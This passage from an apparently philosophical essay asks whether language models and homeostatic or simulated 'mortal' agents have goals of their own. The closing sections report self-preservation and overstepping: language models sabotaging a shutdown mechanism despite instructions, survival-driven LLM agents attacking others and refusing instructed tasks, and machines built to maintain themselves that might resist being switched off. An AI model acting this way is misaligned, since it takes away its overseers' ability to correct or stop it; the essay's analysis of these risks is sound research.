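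However, a goal that nobody intended is not necessarily the system's own. If a thermostat's spring weakens, it may hold a room at 25°C when its owner wanted 20°C. Nobody chose 25°C, but the thermostat does not benefit from it either. The results undermine the claim that training leaves no gap between the intended goal and the one the system pursues, but they do not show that the system has any stake in that goal.

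Another objection is that people can't fully model large networks any more than they can bacteria. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. It estimates that GPT-3 performs about 350 trillion arithmetical operations to summarise a short essay. A person doing one operation every ten seconds, 40 hours a week, would need around 500 million years to do them all.

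Barandiaran and Almendros add that a bacterial cell is also beyond human understanding. In one respect the network is far easier to model, because anyone with its weights can run a copy that behaves the same way under the same conditions. But this doesn't settle which of them is an agent, since a bacterium would still be an agent even if we could model it perfectly.

### What keeps a language model running

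The better argument against language models comes from closure of constraints. While a model answers a question, its weights and the computer's circuits act as constraints, because they shape the processing and stay the same. But answering the question doesn't renew either of them. A bacterium that swam away from food for a week would probably die, whereas a model that gave only wrong answers for a week would keep the same weights, and technicians would still replace any memory chips that failed.

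Barandiaran and Almendros apply the conditions from *Defining Agency* and reach a similar conclusion. A language model isn't an individual in the required sense, because its activity doesn't produce or even directly affect it. It doesn't generate its own norms, and it is at most partly the source of its interactions, since it does nothing until a prompt arrives. They compare it to the main character in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to know what he is doing.

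Developers turn language models into "agents" by adding longer memory, planning, checks on the model's own output, tools, and exchanges with other models. These additions can let a system work for a long time without a new prompt, which makes it more plausible that the system is the source of its actions. But they don't give it any role in maintaining its weights or hardware.

A model that updated its weights from experience would affect itself, but it wouldn't maintain the hardware those weights depend on. Writing the code that trained its successor would be closer to reproduction than to self-maintenance, because it would leave the old model unchanged.

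People and their machines make and repair every part that a language model needs. The model still seems to contribute to its own upkeep, since good answers attract customers, whose payments keep the servers running. A robot vacuum cleaner contributes in the same way if its owner repairs it as long as it finds dirt. A system can depend on others and still meet the criterion. Gut bacteria depend on their hosts for warmth and food, but unlike a language model, they use that food to make their own parts, such as enzymes and membranes.

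### Machines that regulate an artificial body

Some researchers have tried to supply what is missing by giving machines internal needs. An ordinary reinforcement learning system, as *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* explains, chooses actions that maximise the expected value of

R(0) + γR(1) + γ²R(2) + …

Here R(t) is the reward at time t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Homeostatic reinforcement learning derives the reward from the state of a simulated or physical body. The reward for an action is the reduction in D, the distance between an internal variable and its preferred value.

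The reward for eating depends on how much energy the system already has. Suppose the preferred energy level is 10 units and a piece of food adds 3. If the system has 4 units, eating the food reduces D, its distance from the preferred level, from 6 to 3, so the reward is 3. If it has 9 units, it overshoots and D rises from 1 to 2, so the reward is −1.

*On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) criticised earlier research for using hand-written rewards that did not guarantee survival, and proposed maximising the probability of surviving over many steps. Yoshida and colleagues later found that a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour, according to *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024). The energy example suggests a reason, since a system rewarded for every piece of food would keep eating at 9 units.

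Physical robots can regulate such variables too. *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making* describes Mini, a social robot with simulated hunger, thirst, boredom and fatigue. Over 300 time steps, Mini raised its well-being score from 50 to about 90 out of 100 and mostly kept it there. It couldn't reach 100 because it could correct only one deficit at a time while the others got worse. Lewis and Cañamero tested simulated pleasure in a robot that had to survive in its environment (*Hedonic quality or reward?*, 2016). Pleasure improved the robot's viability and made its behaviour more flexible, even when it was unrelated to satisfying a need.

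Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, wanted a machine to develop new motives that nobody had programmed. They point out that even research on curiosity usually starts from a motive the researchers chose, such as "novelty is good". Their "mortal agent" would have only one built-in motive, keeping its internal state within limits, and they suggest that curiosity and a model of the world could emerge from that motive.

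The design combines homeostatic reinforcement learning with meta-reinforcement learning, in which a network learns how to learn a new task. Such a network receives its latest observation, action and reward, and carries information from one step to the next. Horibe and Yoshida match these inputs to an animal's perception of its surroundings, its own movements and its internal state. They cite earlier experiments in which networks of this kind behaved as if they used a model of their environment, although neither their design nor their training method included one. But they report no experiments of their own, so the emergence of new motives remains a hypothesis.

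They also call homeostasis an extrinsic motivation, from which intrinsic ones are supposed to develop. A year later, Horibe and Suzuki cited this proposal among approaches that replace external rewards with internal variables but remain "observer-defined". By their standard, a mortal agent would not have goals of its own merely because it had an internal variable to regulate.

### A simulated life that can end

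Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, built a mortal agent that uses language to stay alive and tested it in simulation. It starts with 350 units of health, which can fall but never rise. In each encounter, a partner makes a request in either a polite or a businesslike style, and the agent chooses one of four replies:

| Reply | Basic cost in health |
|---|---|
| Refuse silently | 0 |
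| Refuse and appeal for protection | 0.25 |
| Answer and appeal for protection | 1.75 |
| Answer and propose protection in exchange | 1.75 |

Unless the agent refuses silently, the partner then decides whether to protect it. Without protection, the encounter does a further 4 units of basic damage. The actual damage also depends on health, h. Apart from some random variation, it is

basic damage × (2 − h/350)

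An agent near death therefore loses almost twice as much health as a new one for the same basic damage. With these numbers, an agent that always refused silently would last about 61 encounters. Near full health, answering uses 1.75 units and protection saves 4, so answering is better than silence only if it brings more than about a 44 per cent chance of protection.

The agent learns which replies lead which partners to protect it, and chooses the reply that it predicts will give it the longest remaining life. In one group of simulations, partners tended to reward appeals when the request was polite and offers of exchange when it was businesslike. In another group, they did the reverse. After 60 encounters, the agents in the two groups had acquired opposite habits, although they had the same objective and learning rule. Agents that used what they had learned about particular partners and request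 styles then lived 5 to 6 per cent longer than agents that ignored those differences.

Chen and Chen also tested what happened when damage didn't last. They took agents that had completed their 60 encounters and restored their health after each turn. Within a turn, giving the kind of answer the partner favoured still added about 0.30 encounters to expected remaining life. The effect on the next turn was exactly zero, whereas in mortal agents the gain carried over. They conclude that lasting damage is what connects an agent's words to its future.

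This conclusion holds in the simulation, but the experiment could hardly have come out otherwise, since restoring an agent's health removes any effect on its later health. The agents whose health was restored also had a different objective, a score for protection minus costs, which didn't include health, so their choices unsurprisingly depended less on health than those of mortal agents. The evidence on learning is more informative. When an agent met a partner with unusual preferences, learning about that partner individually added more than three encounters to the agent's life.

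Chen and Chen say their agent and six existing artificial systems have "synthetic linguistic agency". Such agency requires a body that bears the consequences of action, mutual influence through language, and conditions for continuing that can fail to hold. They accept a simulated body as long as it plays the right causal role. Their agent meets these requirements, but it can't repair itself, and its learning rule and the physics of its body stay fixed throughout its life.

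Simulated cells come closer to closure. In 1974, Maturana, Varela and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model in which a catalyst turned particles into links, and the links joined into a membrane around the catalyst. When a link decayed, a new one could fill the gap. Suzuki and Takashi Ikegami later modelled moving protocells. López-Díaz and Gershenson note that researchers can make a growing number of life's chemical components in the laboratory but can't yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch.

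### Survival variables written by a designer

If a system's origin doesn't decide whether its goals are its own, a survival variable could be a machine's own even though a designer wrote it. It matters more what happens when the variable reaches its limit. In Chen and Chen's simulation, a rule in the program ends the agent's life at zero health. If someone deleted that rule, the program could go on choosing replies, because the mechanism that chooses them doesn't need health to operate. A bacterium that runs out of energy stops because its reactions need energy, not because of a separate rule that someone could delete.

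A robot that recharges its battery is an intermediate case. Its motors will stop if the battery runs flat, whatever its program contains, so its need for charge is real. But it doesn't use the charge to rebuild its motors or its battery.

| System | What it needs to keep going | What happens at the limit | What its activity rebuilds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Chen's agent | A health score | A rule ends the simulated life | Nothing |
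| Robot that recharges itself | Battery charge | The motors stop | None of its lasting parts |
| The simulated cell of 1974 | A membrane around a catalyst | The catalyst can escape | The simulated membrane |
| Bacterium | Metabolism | Its reactions stop | Its enzymes, membrane and motors |

The simulated cell from 1974 lacks full closure even within its own world, because its catalyst is present from the start and never needs renewing. The computer that runs the simulation also depends entirely on people.

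Ohmura and colleagues have a different reason for doubting that a system could determine a numerical target for itself. They argue that an absolute value means nothing without an objective scale, and that such scales come from social consensus. This is persuasive for a well-being score out of 100, but less so for a bacterium's internal pressure, because the bacterium will burst at a certain pressure whatever units people use to measure it.

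None of this rules out a machine with goals of its own. López-Díaz and Gershenson caution that the difference between external and internal purposes can't by itself separate every organism from every possible machine. A machine that used energy to rebuild the parts that gathered the energy would have an internal purpose, even if engineers had built the first version.

### Three philosophical positions

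Enactivists hold that cognition depends on the activity of a body that maintains itself, but they can still disagree about artificial systems. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a language model, which they call an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks", can take part in real conversations without being an autonomous agent. Chen and Chen also start from enactivist theory, but accept that a simulation can meet the theory's requirements. Barandiaran and Almendros have the stronger position on closure, because nothing Chen and Chen's agent does keeps its program or computer running.

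Jaeger goes further and argues that no purely algorithmic system can be an agent, even if it controls a robot. In 2024 he and several colleagues defended a similar view in a paper whose subtitle calls agency and cognition "fundamentally not computational". Engineers separate a computer's software from its hardware so that the same machine can run many programs. In a cell the two are inseparable, because the enzymes that read genes are products of genes and need the conditions inside the cell to fold into their working shapes.

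Jaeger accepts that a program can imitate this circular production, but he doubts that it could capture everything an organism might do. He relies on contested mathematical arguments from Robert Rosen and others. The separation of software from hardware also seems to support a weaker conclusion than he wants. If a factory's software directed robots that repaired the factory and replaced its computers, the factory would maintain the constraints on which its activity depended, even though an engineer could still copy the software to another machine. Jaeger gives good reasons to think that present-day computers lack closure, but not that every machine under algorithmic control must lack it.

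He also claimed in 2023 that algorithms can't deal with ambiguous or ill-defined problems. This is hard to defend now that systems can turn vague requests into long pieces of work. But his argument about self-production doesn't depend on that claim, since a system could be very good at such work without making any of its own parts.

Other philosophers require much less for agency. Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024) that artificial reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which search ahead using a model of their environment can do something that could reasonably be called acting for reasons. Luciano Floridi, whose view Barandiaran and Almendros discuss, describes systems like GPT as "agency without intelligence". He requires only that a system can act on its environment and be affected by it, with some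 independence from outside control.

Barandiaran and Almendros object that this is too liberal, because it doesn't distinguish actions from other events. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, for example, but being pushed towards it by the wind is not. The objection has less force against Butlin, because a reinforcement learner isn't just moved by outside forces. It changes its behaviour according to the results, as a chess program does when it learns from its defeats.

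Much of this disagreement is about what the word "agent" should mean. Butlin's conditions identify systems that learn to pursue a goal, while closure identifies systems whose own activity keeps them in existence. A reinforcement learner can meet Butlin's conditions without achieving closure. Butlin assumes there are several forms of agency, so he can accept that organisms have a kind that reinforcement learners lack.

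### Harm without goals of one's own

A system that fails Horibe and Suzuki's criterion can still pursue goals effectively and do a great deal of harm. A guided missile, for example, gains nothing from reaching its target but can kill the people there. Closure concerns what a system's activity does for the system itself, so its absence does not show that the system is harmless to others.

Barandiaran and Almendros warn against dismissing language models as mere statistical machines, because this leads people to overlook the models' real capacities and risks. Jaeger argues that algorithms lack true agency, so people should treat them as tools and concentrate on the dangers of narrow systems. But the results on unintended goals show that a tool can pursue something its makers never asked for, and a tool that does this well could be dangerous in much the same way as a hostile agent.

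A system might resist being switched off without having any stake in its survival. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, because they can't reach the goal if someone turns them off. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported that several language models in an artificial computing environment sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when instructed not to interfere with it. In some conditions this happened in up to 97 per cent of trials.

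Adding a survival variable can also change what a language model does. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes one of the six systems on Chen and Chen's list, in which Masumori and Ikegami gave language models simulated bodies that lost energy and died when it ran out. Under extreme scarcity, the strongest models attacked others at rates above 80 per cent. When the researchers told models to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly zone, compliance fell from 100 to 33 per cent. The models may only have been following patterns in human writing about survival, since nobody had trained them to keep these bodies alive.

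Horibe and Suzuki nevertheless suggest that engineers who want genuinely autonomous machines should stop minimising external error and build systems that create and satisfy their own viability constraints. They hope that such systems would collaborate with people rather than merely comply, and that this would create "productive friction". Their paper doesn't discuss what would happen if a machine's self-maintenance conflicted with human interests.

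Such a conflict could be harder to resolve than the shutdown resistance that Schlatter and colleagues observed. A model that avoids shutdown only to finish a task has no reason to do so once the task is complete or its developers have cancelled it. A machine that acted to maintain itself would have a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its task, and it might be difficult to switch off if it could also repair itself. Chen and Chen ask how people might govern or negotiate with artificial agents that have lasting bodies and futures, and how people might care for them, since a machine with something to lose could be harmed as well as cause harm.
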